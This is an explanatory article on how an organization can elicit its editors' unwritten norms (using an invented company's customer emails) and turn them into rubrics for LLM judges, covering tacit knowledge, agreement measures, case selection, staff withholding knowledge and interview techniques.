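# Turning unwritten organizational norms into rubrics for AI evaluators

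## What unwritten norms are and what an AI evaluator needs from a rubric

An unwritten norm is a standard that members of an organization use to judge work but have not written down. Most workplaces have many. A newcomer to a newspaper or a law firm gets the rulebook in the first week, then spends a year or two learning what the organization actually accepts, mostly from corrections to their work. Organizations now want software to do some of this judging. The usual tool is an AI evaluator, or LLM judge, which is a language model that takes a piece of work and a rubric and returns a verdict. A rubric is a written set of criteria with rules for scoring each one and combining the scores. Before a model can judge by an unwritten norm, someone has to learn the norm from the people who hold it, a process called elicitation.

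A hypothetical software company emails its customers about outages, price changes and new features, and a small team of editors reads every draft. One draft reads: "Oops! Our billing page took a little nap this morning. It's wide awake now, so there's nothing you need to do." The spelling and facts are right, and the draft breaks no rule in the style sheet. Two editors separately reject it as "not us". When the head of support asks why, one says it's a bit much and the other says she just knows. The company would like an AI evaluator to catch such drafts before they reach the editors. The editors are its norm holders, the people whose judgments the organization treats as expressing the norm.

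### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described the editors' predicament in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". He argued that much of scientists' work rests on skill that they pick up through experience and find hard to put into words, and that a skilled performer may follow rules without knowing them as rules. Polanyi cared most about knowledge that people cannot put into words. Rubric writers need a broader definition of tacit knowledge that also covers what people could put into words but haven't, because a model has no access to either kind.

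The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, splits tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what stands in the way of stating it.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realize what the other person needs to hear. People can make it explicit, at least a bit at a time. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body and brain, as with riding a bicycle. Cyclists can't explain how they balance, but scientists could in principle work it out and write it down. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and using it well means judging from context what the group would accept. Collins holds that nobody can make this third kind explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that somebody may one day find a scientific explanation of the social.

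The three usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. In the 1970s, Collins began studying how physicists learned to build a new type of laser, and at the time he described the process as closer to learning a language than to collecting facts. He later concluded that much of what those builders lacked had been relational. That should encourage anyone working with an editor who "just knows", because some of what she knows may be a plain rule that no one has asked her for.

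Collins's example of a master baker is less encouraging. He says a machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. That judgment is collective, and it is the kind an AI evaluator is meant to make. Still, an organization sorting emails only needs criteria that lead to the right verdict often enough, not a full statement of the norm, and it has to test how often they do.

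Collins has since applied the argument to language models. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) return to an earlier survey in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the orthodox design of their detectors. One respondent called it professionally done and said its author knew how to write a scientific paper, but the physicists chose not to pursue it. Their reasons included an unfamiliar journal, an unknown author, a closed circle of citations and "tacit aspects of style". Collins and Thorne remark that one could formalize the point about citations with an index of self-citation, but that it is hard to know where to set the threshold.

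Collins and Thorne conclude that such decisions rest on knowledge built up through conversation, mostly spoken, within closed groups of experts, and that language models cannot or do not currently access those conversations. This seems right for an organization's norms, and a more capable model would not change it, because the obstacle is access. But an organization can provide some of that access. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between people who know each other as a continuation of conversation, and a company has plenty of those. It can also record its editors and give the model what they said.

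### Where a norm gets stuck

Requirements engineering, the discipline of finding out what a planned software system has to do, has struggled with this for decades. An analyst interviews a customer, writes a specification, and discovers months later that the customer left out something obvious. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013), in *Unpacking Tacit Knowledge for Requirements Engineering*, describe the problem with four properties that a piece of knowledge, *k*, can have or lack:

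- *k* is **accessible** to a person who can use it in reasoning or acting. The test is behaviour: the person must actually have used it in some task, and need not be aware of having it.
- *k* is **expressible** by a person who is able to put it into a document, where "document" covers anything from a book to a video recording.
- *k* is **articulated** once somebody has done so.
- *k* is **relevant** if the project needs it to reach its goal.

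Polanyi's idea then comes out as a short formula:

tacit(*k*) = accessible(*k*) and not expressible(*k*)

Unwritten norms fit a looser definition of tacit knowledge: it is relevant, accessible to the people who hold it, and not articulated. Some of these norms are therefore tacit in Polanyi's strict sense, and others have simply not been written down. Which group a norm belongs to depends on how much effort someone can put into articulating it. Gervasi and colleagues imagine a customer, Ann, who could specify the exact colour she wants if she took a year off to study colorimetry, but who for practical purposes cannot express it.

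One of their field notes shows that these properties do not always occur together. In an air-traffic control room, an assistant told the chief controller that a colleague in a neighbouring sector wanted a change of course for "this". The chief thought for a moment, observed that the aircraft was slow, and chose a route. Nobody had said the plane's call sign. The chief's knowledge of which plane it was showed only in what he did, and the ethnographer watching could not follow. In a later interview, the chief could explain in outline how he had worked out which plane it was from the flight strips or the radar.

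Accessibility, expressibility and articulation can each be true or false for the customer and for the analyst. Adding relevance makes seven yes-or-no values, which give 128 possible situations. Gervasi and colleagues describe ten of these and suggest an action for each. Five of the ten also apply to the invented company, with the evaluator in the analyst's place.

| Where the norm fails | At the invented company | Action, after Gervasi and colleagues |
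|---|---|---|
| Not accessible to the person questioned | A marketing director speaks for the editors but has never reviewed a draft | Find the person who has the knowledge |
| Accessible, not expressible | An editor reliably rejects drafts like the "little nap" email and can't say why | Find a medium in which she can express it, such as a recording of her at work |
| Expressible, not articulated | Every editor knows that outage emails carry no jokes, and none has written it down | Ask more questions |
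| Articulated, not accessible to the reader | The editors write "warm but not chummy" | Bring in someone who can translate |
| Articulated, not relevant | One editor dislikes semicolons | Filter it out |

The fourth row is a bigger concern with an AI evaluator than with a human analyst. An analyst who doesn't understand "chummy" can ask what it means, but a model will normally return a verdict anyway. It will use whatever reading of the word its training makes likely, and the verdict will look like any other.

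### Why people leave it unsaid

Gervasi and colleagues call knowledge that the customer has and the analyst lacks an "unknown known", the category missing from Donald Rumsfeld's list of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. They give four reasons why it stays with the customer, each of which calls for a different remedy. The customer may withhold it for personal advantage, or may not see its value. The customer may also try to share it but be unable to put it into words, or may not realize they have it.

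Better questions do little when people deliberately withhold what they know. An editor at the invented company who suspects that the evaluator will replace her has good reason to stay vague. A change in her situation would help, such as a guarantee about her job or the final say on the rubric.

When people don't see the value of what they know, a concrete question is often enough to bring it out. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, ran 34 simulated interviews, one of them with an art historian who wanted software for attributing paintings to artists. He had not thought it relevant to mention that many of the pictures he needed existed only on paper, in specialized photo libraries. When the analyst asked which file format the pictures were in, he replied that no digital archive existed. The question worked because the analyst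 had wrongly assumed that the pictures were digital.

Knowledge that people can't articulate is harder to elicit. *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare* (Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues, 2018) reviews the standard elicitation techniques as part of a project to learn from clinical experts how early dementia might show in a person's computer use. In card sorting, for example, an expert sorts cards bearing the field's concepts several times, using a different criterion each time. This can help bring out knowledge that experts have held back or undervalued. But Sutcliffe and colleagues warn that neither card sorting nor the related techniques they review are guaranteed to work for knowledge that experts can use but not easily express. For that, they suggest skilled observers who watch what the expert does and then ask about it. Interviewers and observers have several such methods, each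 with its own weaknesses.

A person who doesn't know she holds a norm can't volunteer it, and nobody else knows to ask, so her decisions are the only evidence. If an editor has rejected all eleven drafts that thank customers for their patience, she has a rule against thanking them for it, whatever she says in an interview.

The first two reasons correspond to Collins's relational kind, so a project can expect to write down most of a norm that has gone unstated mainly through secrecy or oversight. The other two reasons don't show whether a norm can be written down. An editor who doesn't state her norm may be following a rule that someone else could state after reading her rejections, or relying on a collective judgment that nobody could state.

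### The parts of a rubric

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to grade essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of their use with language models, lists four requirements for a rubric's criteria, and "not us" meets none of them. The criteria should be explicit and in natural language, organized in relation to one another, separable into independent units, and verifiable, so that different evaluators can check each one and get the same result.

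The basic part is the criterion, one statement that a piece of work can meet or fail, or meet to a degree. Each criterion has a scoring rule, which may be a plain yes or no or a scale. An anchor example, a real or specially written sample, shows what a criterion or a score means. A gate is a criterion whose failure rejects the work whatever its other scores. Finally there is a rule for combining the scores into a verdict. A first attempt at the invented company might look like this:

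| Criterion for outage emails (invented) | Scoring |
|---|---|
| The email does not blame the customer | Gate: yes or no |
| The email names the service that failed | 0 or 1 |
| The email tells readers what they need to do, if anything | 0 or 1 |
| The tone suits the trouble the outage caused | 0, 1 or 2, with an anchor example for each |

A draft passes if it clears the gate and earns at least three of the four points.

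Rubrics differ in how finely they divide an evaluation. Chen and colleagues distinguish holistic rubrics, which ask for one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which make every criterion a yes-or-no proposition. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, uses 48,562 yes-or-no criteria written by physicians. Finer rubrics are not always better. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang in which evaluators making a holistic judgment with a detailed rubric beat atomic ones on tasks that demanded completeness, because a long checklist made large omissions harder to spot. A separate and more contested question is whether a norm such as a company's voice can be split into criteria without losing part of its meaning.

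### How a language model applies a rubric

A language model takes in text and generates more text one fragment at a time. At each step, it computes how probable every possible next fragment is, given everything before it. Everything an AI evaluator does with a rubric happens through this process. A typical run on the "little nap" email goes as follows.

1. A program assembles one long text, the prompt, from the instructions, the rubric with its anchor examples, and the draft.
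2. The model generates an answer on the first criterion, often quoting the relevant words of the draft before giving a verdict. The email blames nobody, so it clears the gate.
3. The model moves down the list. The email names the billing page (1 point) and tells readers that they need do nothing (1 point).
4. On tone, the model compares the draft with the anchor examples. If the example for a score of 0 is a jokey email about lost invoices, a 0 is likely.
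5. Ordinary code reads off the scores and applies the combining rule. The draft has two points out of four and fails.

The result depends on the fourth step, since the first three criteria were never the problem. Without anchor examples, the model has only the phrase "suits the trouble" and whatever it learned in training, which includes many cheerful corporate apologies. It could easily award two points, and the rubric would then pass the same email that the invented company's editors threw out. The evaluator needs a rubric to state the part of the norm that outsiders don't already share, in a form the evaluator can compare with the draft.

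It also needs safeguards against its own biases. Chen and colleagues report that evaluators' scores shift with the order of the items in a rubric. Small changes in wording also shift the verdicts of models that judge safety. Evaluators also favour text from their own model family. In one study, they marked up to half of wrong answers as meeting the criteria, even though the criteria were fully objective. A company that uses one model to draft its emails should therefore be cautious about using a model from the same family to judge them.

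### Measuring agreement

To find out whether an evaluator has the norm, an organization compares its verdicts with those of the norm holders. The obvious measure is the share of cases on which the two agree, and it misleads when most work passes. Two people who each approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they approve at random. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

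kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Suppose that two editors at the invented company grade the same 100 drafts, again with invented numbers:

| | Editor B passes | Editor B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Editor A passes** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Editor A fails** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
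| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two editors agree on 70 + 10 = 80 drafts, so observed agreement is 0.80. If each editor kept the same pass rate but gave verdicts at random, both would pass a draft with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

At least one of the two invented editors rejected 30 of the drafts, but both rejected only 10 of those, or a third, which is much less reassuring than 80 percent. The editors may agree about the "little nap" email and still have quite different ideas of what "not us" covers.

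An evaluator that passes every draft without reading it would agree with editor A on 80 of the 100 drafts, as often as editor B did. But its expected chance agreement with editor A is also 0.80 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0), so kappa is zero.

Kappa depends on how common failures are. If the two invented editors had each failed half the drafts and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. So a kappa from ordinary drafts isn't comparable to one from a set chosen to include many bad drafts, and anyone reporting kappa should include the pass rates.

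## Choosing whose judgment to record and which cases to collect

An agreement score compares an evaluator with particular people, so its usefulness depends on choosing the right people. If the invented company tested its evaluator against the marketing director, who has never reviewed a draft, a kappa of 0.9 would show only that the evaluator had learned the director's taste. The company has to decide whose judgment represents the norm before it interviews anyone. It also needs drafts for those people to judge, and the ones on file may be a poor sample.

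### Who speaks for the norm

Senior practitioners have seen the most unusual cases, and their verdict usually settles an argument, but some of them no longer do the daily work and may describe the standard as it was when they did. Frontline staff apply the norm every day and know its exceptions, though under deadline they take shortcuts that nobody would defend. The audience can tell whether an email was clear or grating, but not whether it sounded like the company. A language model can list criteria within seconds, but these reflect what writers in general regard as good work.

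A manager who picks frontline staff over executives as norm holders is also deciding whose standard has authority. That choice need not depend on technical skill. In Lorica's *Let Domain Experts Build the Agents* (2026), two engineers from the ride-hailing company Lyft describe a platform on which domain experts with no technical training build customer-support agents. The main benefit they report is faster development, which does not show whether the experts' agents are any better.

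### What experts, lay users and models ask for

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) compared three of these sources directly. They recruited five dietitians, who averaged twelve years' experience, five mathematics teachers, who averaged eight years, and ten lay users. Five of the lay users had consulted a nutrition professional, and the other five had worked with a tutor or teaching assistant. Five language models did the same task: GPT-4o, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two versions of Claude 3.5.

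Each field had three scenarios, such as advising a person with Crohn's disease or giving a student a hint on an algebra problem. Participants read a scenario and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then spent about fifteen minutes reading three AI-written answers and adding or revising criteria. The models went through the same two phases with deliberately minimal instructions.

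| Source | Example criterion for advice on breakfast cereal | Nutrition, before and after seeing answers | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Recommend cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein | 22, then 26 | 14, then 17 |
| Lay users | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | 19, then 14 | 13, then 14 |
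| Language models | Assess the added sugars in detail, with their potential impact | 27, then 23 | 26, then 18 |

The numbers are the average number of criteria per participant or model, added up from the study's averages for each topic. The second number in each pair counts only new and revised criteria.

Before seeing any answers, the models wrote the most criteria, but Szymanski and colleagues found these criteria generic and close to the wording of the scenario. Experts set thresholds, ruled things out and thought about what would help the person in the long run. Dietitians, for instance, wanted the answer to include a question about the person's dietary history. Lay users cared more about whether they could follow and use the advice, so they asked for plain language, clear headings and food they could afford.

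Reading the answers changed what people asked for. The dietitians at first wrote no criteria about formatting or about how understandable the answer was. Afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 about formatting and 4.2 about understandability. Faults in the answers prompted many of the additions. For example, when an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a criterion excluding both. The models mostly turned what they had just read into criteria. Sometimes the models' criteria were the opposite of the experts'. One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, while a model's criterion called for a breakdown of the next steps.

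All three groups also began to reward features the answers already had, such as bullet points and an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues leave open how much of this was criteria drift (a change in people's criteria caused by grading examples) and how much was a reaction to those particular answers. They recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them any output and then, if the budget allows, bringing them back to annotate outputs slowly. Lay users can contribute during ordinary usability testing, and models can draft routine checks at the start.

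The study is small, and it did not test whether an evaluator judges better with the experts' criteria. Its models date from 2024, and current ones would probably write sharper criteria. Even so, a current model would write better criteria for nutrition than for a house voice, because dietary guidelines are public and the invented editors' reasons for rejecting a draft are not. A model's list is still useful as a baseline. Criteria on both the model's list and the editors' are probably common knowledge, and those that only the editors list are the most likely to need anchor examples.

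### Which cases to collect

The best cases are usually ones that the organization has already decided. Records of past accept and reject decisions include the verdict. An edit history also shows where the problems were, because the original draft can be compared with the version that went out. Complaints can expose work that the norm holders should not have passed, though few readers complain. Near misses are pieces that almost went the other way, such as an email that an editor stopped minutes before it was due to go out. Organizations rarely file near misses separately, so someone has to ask for them or search the team's chat.

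Most archives consist largely of approved work, which is the least informative kind. Suppose editors reject any email above a certain level of jokiness on a scale from 0 to 10. Approved drafts at 0, 1 and 2 show only that the limit is at least 2, and another hundred approvals at 1 would add nothing. A rejected draft at 9 shows that the limit is below 9. An approved draft at 5 and a rejected one at 6 show that it is at least 5 but below 6.

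Rejections are even more valuable because real norms have more than one dimension. A rejected draft breaks at least one of the editors' rules, and an editor can often point to the place, while an approved draft breaks none and gives little hint of what the rules are. The dietitian excluded the paleo diet because an answer had recommended it, and good answers would have given her no reason to mention it. Some approved work is still necessary, because rejections alone don't show which of their features were harmless.

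### Norms recovered from removed comments

People can learn norms from decisions without speaking to those who made the decisions. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues studied Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits, in *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018). Members of each community act as moderators and remove unacceptable comments. About half of all subreddits have no explicit rules, so the removals are often the best record of what a community forbids.

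Reddit does not display removed comments, so the researchers had to save them in advance. Their program logged public comments as they appeared, checked each one again after 24 hours, and looked up the original text of any that a moderator had removed. After cleaning, they had 2.8 million removals from 100 subreddits over ten months. The analysis then had four steps:

1. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier, a program that predicts whether the moderators there would remove a given comment.
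2. They ran every classifier on all 2.8 million comments, to estimate what each community would have done with the others' removals.
3. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree.
4. Within each group, software sorted the comments into topics, and three annotators read ten comments from each topic and named the norm that they broke.

This produced 8 norms that almost all the subreddits enforced, 21 that groups of them shared, and 15 specific to single subreddits. Many of these norms did not appear in any written rules. Moderators of r/AskReddit, a question-and-answer forum, removed comments that cited Wikipedia as a source, and several communities removed comments that only expressed thanks.

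The annotators could not identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics, and the classifiers made many mistakes, averaging 71.4% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed removals and false alarms. Some of the norms the annotators did name, such as a ban on "excessive hedging", depend on outsiders' reading of a few comments. An organization can do better by showing a puzzling group of rejections to the people who made them.

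### How archives mislead

Companies often lose rejected work too. When an editor rewrites a draft and saves over it, the archive is left with only successes. The surest remedy is to start saving every piece on arrival, as the Reddit researchers did. For earlier work, a company can search inboxes and version histories.

A piece that nobody rejected may not have been approved by anyone. Chandrasekharan and colleagues note that moderators do not see every comment, so some that broke a norm stayed up. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), a later study that counts comments breaking the eight near-universal norms, adds that some subreddits have chosen to allow what those norms forbid. A comment may therefore stay up because moderators missed it or because the subreddit allows it. In a company archive, it helps to separate work that an editor read from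 work that went out unread.

Rejections can mislead as well. Moderators often remove all the replies to a removed comment, regardless of content, so the researchers discarded just over a million such replies. Similarly, an editor might drop a good outage email because engineers fixed the outage before it was sent. The researchers also lacked the surrounding conversations, without which some removals made no sense. A company should save the circumstances along with the draft, such as how long the outage lasted and whether customers lost data, and record the date because norms change.

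Some norms don't appear in an organization's records because nobody breaks them. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call these "passive norms". At the invented company, no writer has ever opened an outage email with a sales offer, so the archive contains no rejection of one. A language model that drafts emails might do so. The company can create the missing examples by writing a few deliberately bad drafts and asking the editors to judge them.

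### Why staff may hold back

Past decisions have a clear advantage over interviews because people made them before the project gave them any reason to hide how they judge. Of the four reasons knowledge goes unspoken, an AI project is most likely to cause deliberate withholding.

In *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, Sarah O'Connor compares such projects to the work of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who sent managers with stopwatches onto American factory floors in the early twentieth century. Taylor wanted to codify what he called the workers' "mass of rule-of-thumb or traditional knowledge". Under his system, each worker was then told what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Strikes broke out in workplaces that adopted it.

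O'Connor argues that employers now depend more on workers' consent, because a stopwatch cannot capture professional judgment. The investment firm Bridgewater found that general-purpose models correctly identified relevant financial news only about half the time, even with better prompts. A smaller model that Bridgewater trained with its own experts and data was correct about 85% of the time. O'Connor expects that workers with this kind of knowledge will have more leverage than they realize, and that workplaces without trust will struggle.

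The best evidence that people hold back what they know comes from an experiment. Cullen, Li and Li (2025, *Labor as Capital*) showed 1,039 full-time US workers one of two short videos about AI at work. Only one video explained that AI systems can learn from records of employees doing their jobs. Workers who saw that video scored 35% higher than the others on an index of unwillingness to share knowledge with their employer.

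These were statements of intent, and the evidence on behaviour is less settled. The participants earned money by taking surveys, so the researchers also asked whether an AI project could use their answers from that day. The video made people only about 3% less willing, a marginally significant difference. A later version of the experiment, with 971 participants, offered a $10 bonus for such data. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 41% of those who saw the explanation refused, compared with 25% of the others. Sharing survey answers is very different from explaining a house style to an employer, so the size of the effect may not be the same.

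Surveys of office workers offer similar evidence, though companies with something to sell commissioned them. Workplace Journal's *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds* (2025) reports that, of 4,000 people surveyed by the technology consultancy Adaptavist, 35% said they were guarding knowledge to protect their jobs, and 38% were reluctant to train others in their own strengths. Fortune (2026) covered another survey, by Writer, which sells AI agents, and a research partner, in which 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The survey's definition of sabotage seems to include simply refusing to use AI tools.

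Withheld expertise can be hard to spot. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) describes a Chinese "anti-distillation" tool that rewrites an employee's instructions so that they still look professional but leave out the expertise. China Daily tried it on editorial guidance that advised writers to open a feature by placing a character in a specific, active scene. In the tool's version, the opening "can take different forms", depending on the effect the writer wants. Almost any opening would pass a criterion based on that. Rubric writers can check a criterion against past decisions. If rejected work meets it as often as approved work does, the criterion doesn't help distinguish the two on its own.

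House norms may be especially vulnerable to experts holding back what they know. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that workers will give up some improvement in AI output to protect their bargaining power over wages. Their interests are most compatible with training an AI on tasks where a non-expert can check the quality and where people cannot easily improve the AI's output. A house voice doesn't meet the first condition. In the invented example, only the editors can tell whether a draft is "us", so they could give uninformative answers without anyone else noticing.

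The terms an employer offers therefore matter, according to an economic model by Joshua Gans and Peter Landry that Nordqvist (2026) describes in *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers*. In Cullen and colleagues' own model, workers who can each sell their own data have no reason to withhold it, but one person's data partly replaces another's, so every sale weakens the position of colleagues. Negotiating the terms jointly removes this problem. When editors share a norm, one editor's data replaces the others' almost entirely, so once one of them has explained the norm, the others have little left to sell.

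### The invented company's choice

The invented company picks three editors as its norm holders: the longest-serving one, the one who handles most outage emails, and one who joined last year and only recently learned the norm. It uses customer complaints to help find cases and a language model's list of criteria as a baseline. Before any interviews, the company agrees with the three editors together that the evaluator will only screen drafts, that the editors will keep their jobs, and that they will have the final say on the rubric.

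The company's publishing tool stores only the emails that went out, but writers submit drafts by email, so the rejected ones are still in the editors' inboxes. The company takes 300 drafts from the past year (this and all the company's other figures are invented). It sets aside 200 as a held-out set, human-judged examples used only to test the rubric, not to write it. It draws these 200 at random so the test reflects the ordinary mix of good and bad drafts.

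The editors reject about one draft in five, so the held-out set should contain about 40 rejections. If the evaluator caught 30 of those 40 (75%), its true catch rate could plausibly be from 62% to 88%. If the held-out set were half the size and the evaluator still caught 75%, the range would be 56% to 94%.

The company picks the other 100 drafts by hand for writing the rubric: 50 rejections, 30 borderline cases and 20 ordinary approvals. Each editor marks all 300 drafts as pass or fail without seeing the original verdict. The colleague who will write the rubric sees only those 100 hand-picked drafts.

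## Interviewing and observing the people who hold the norm

The editors at the invented company have marked their drafts, and someone now has to find out why they made those marks. Asking the editors gives only part of the answer, because experts leave out a great deal when they explain their work, even when they are trying to teach it.

In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts*, Sullivan and colleagues (2014) measured how much three experts at the University of Southern California left out when teaching. They filmed each one teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, and compared the lessons with a master list of 46 steps that three other surgeons had helped draw up. On average, the experts left out 71% of the clinical knowledge on the list, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions.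 They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

The same three experts then sat for a cognitive task analysis, an interview designed to bring out the knowledge and judgment behind skilled work. When they described the operation in their own way, they covered 44% of the steps. Structured questions raised that to 66%.

The study covered only three experts and one operation, so its percentages are imprecise. Sullivan and colleagues plausibly explain that experts omit things unintentionally because much of their knowledge has become automatic. The experts omitted decisions most often, and those are what a rubric needs most. Even after the structured questions, each expert had left out about a third of the master list, so it is better to interview more than one editor. The true gap may be larger, because the list also came from surgeons and could not include a step that none of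 them mentioned.

Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, reviewed 80 studies of how clinicians make decisions. They repeat the claim that experts may leave out up to 70% of a task, but the study they cite is of the same operation, so this is not a second measurement. The review is more useful as a record of the methods researchers use. Of the 80 studies, 73 used interviews, 27 used observation and 10 used thinking aloud, and just over half combined several sources.

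### Techniques and sample questions

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks everyone the same prepared questions, such as "What must every outage email contain?" This makes the answers easy to compare across editors and keeps an editor from spending an hour on one thing they dislike. Structured interviews work well for unwritten rules that everyone knows, but they only cover subjects the interviewer has thought of.

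The critical decision method starts from something that actually happened. Gary Klein and two colleagues developed it in 1988 with fireground commanders, in a project for the US Army Research Institute, according to Klein's web page *Critical Decision Method*. With an editor, it might go like this:

1. The editor picks a draft that was hard to judge, or that a less experienced colleague would have passed.
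2. She tells the story of that draft from start to finish, and the interviewer mostly listens.
3. Together they put the events in order and mark each point where she could have decided differently.
4. The interviewer goes back to each of those points and asks questions such as "What did you notice first?"
5. The interviewer changes the facts: "If the outage had lasted five minutes instead of five hours, would you have kept the joke?"

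*Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes questions that bring out the cues an expert relies on, the fine distinctions she makes and her sense of whether a case is typical. But the method depends on memory, so an editor who explains in October why she rejected a draft in March may be reconstructing her reasons.

Thinking aloud removes the delay between making a judgment and explaining it. The interviewer hands the editor a new draft, asks, "Could you read this and say whatever comes into your head?" and then stays quiet except for an occasional "keep talking". The recording shows which line stopped her, which is often more useful than the reason she gives. But an editor who judges quickly can have little to say, and if she rejects the "little nap" email at its first word, she may only say "no".

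In laddering, the interviewer starts from a word the editor has already used and asks either "Why does that matter?", to find its purpose, or "How can you tell?", to find what on the page prompted it. Suppose an editor calls a draft chummy. Asked why that matters, the editor might say that customers who have lost a day's work don't want a friend. Asked how they can tell, they might point to the word "oops". An evaluator can look for "oops", while the purpose helps the rubric writer with cases that nobody foresaw. Giving reasons can distort preferences, so it helps that the invented editors marked their drafts before anyone asked them why.

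For card sorting, the interviewer prints about twenty drafts on cards and asks the editor which ones belong together. If the editor first sorts them by how bad the news is, rather than by subject, this shows that a single rule about tone isn't enough. She might never have mentioned the severity of the news in answer to a question.

In a repertory grid, a technique that the psychologist George Kelly devised in the 1950s, the editor supplies the scales herself. The interviewer lays out three drafts and asks, "How are two of these alike, and different from the third?" Her answer gives one end of a scale, and the interviewer asks for the opposite end. New sets of three produce new scales until she starts repeating herself. She then rates every draft on every scale. Part of an invented grid might look like this:

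| Scale, from 1 to 5 | "Little nap" outage | Late invoices | New export tool | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (1) to playful (5) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Leaves the reader alone (1) to wants a reaction (5) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Editor's verdict | Rejected | Passed | Passed | Rejected |

Both rejected drafts in this grid scored high on wanting a reaction. A playful draft passed and a fairly plain one failed, so the grid doesn't point to playfulness, which anyone who had read only the "little nap" email would blame. Four drafts are too few to prove anything, but they give the interviewer a better question to ask next.

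An observer sits beside the editor while she works through the morning's drafts, and notes what she changes, what she skips and whom she consults. The observer waits until the next pause to ask about a particular moment: "You went back to the subject line before you rejected that one. What were you checking?"

### Which techniques work best

*Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviewed empirical studies from software engineering that compared many of these techniques. It concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, appeared to be among the most effective, while card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to be less effective. The analyst's experience did not seem to matter, which is encouraging for a company with no trained interviewers. The review called these findings preliminary because nobody had replicated most of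 the studies.

Two members of that team, Dieste and Juristo, later published *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (2011). They kept 26 of 564 publications, which reported 30 studies, and drew from them 17 findings about interviewing, laddering, sorting and protocol analysis, the study of what people say while thinking aloud. The studies covered 43 techniques and 50 measures but yielded only 100 results, little more than two per technique. Dieste and Juristo could not use meta-analysis, the usual statistical method of pooling results. Their review is a reason to begin with a structured interview, but only a weak one for leaving out card sorting.

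It's also unclear whether the ranking holds for matters of taste. A customer who wants booking software can usually say, when asked, who should be able to cancel a booking, but an editor can't always say what makes an email sound wrong. With sorting and repertory grids, she only has to compare real drafts, so these methods may work better for a house voice than they did for software. This is a guess that neither review tested.

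Interviews can get people talking about taste. In *Demystifying Tacit Knowledge in Graphic Design*, Son, Choi and colleagues (2024) collected 123 examples of tacit knowledge from ten professional graphic designers. One was "harmoniously arranging images to match the background". This names a skill but doesn't explain how to recognize harmony, which a criterion would need to do. The researchers found that such knowledge depends heavily on intuition, though designers can share it without words. They recommend tools that record what designers do and let the designers add their reasons.

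Mathematics tutoring provides a more direct test of what interviews miss. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide for responding to a child's mistake. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared this guide with one GPT-4o wrote after reading 320 tutoring conversations, each with an expert's reply. In the study, 87 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics received the interview guide and 91 others received the model's. Everyone then replied to five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring.

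The people with the model's guide came about half a point closer to the experts' scores on average. Most of that difference came from the scores for caring, where they were 0.8 points closer. The two guides did not differ significantly on usefulness. The interview guide mentioned encouragement only as one of several strategies a tutor might choose, while the model's guide listed acknowledging the child's effort and ending on a positive note as separate steps.

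This compares only one guide with another, and GPT-4o wrote one of them and also marked the replies. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did about as well as the one from the interviews, so the experts' answers may just have made an awkward guide. Even so, the pattern should worry anyone who relies on interviews to capture a house voice. A house voice is mostly about how things are said, and the interview guide fell short on how to talk about a mistake, though it held up on what to do about one.

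### Misunderstandings as clues

An interviewer can often learn something from misunderstanding an editor. Ferrari and colleagues, the team who interviewed the art historian, came to this view after picking out 232 ambiguous fragments from their 34 interviews. One customer wanted an app to show how long he would wait for a bus and where the bus was. The analyst couldn't see why he wanted the location, and asked. The customer then explained for the first time that he wanted to know whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic, so that he could choose another way to travel.

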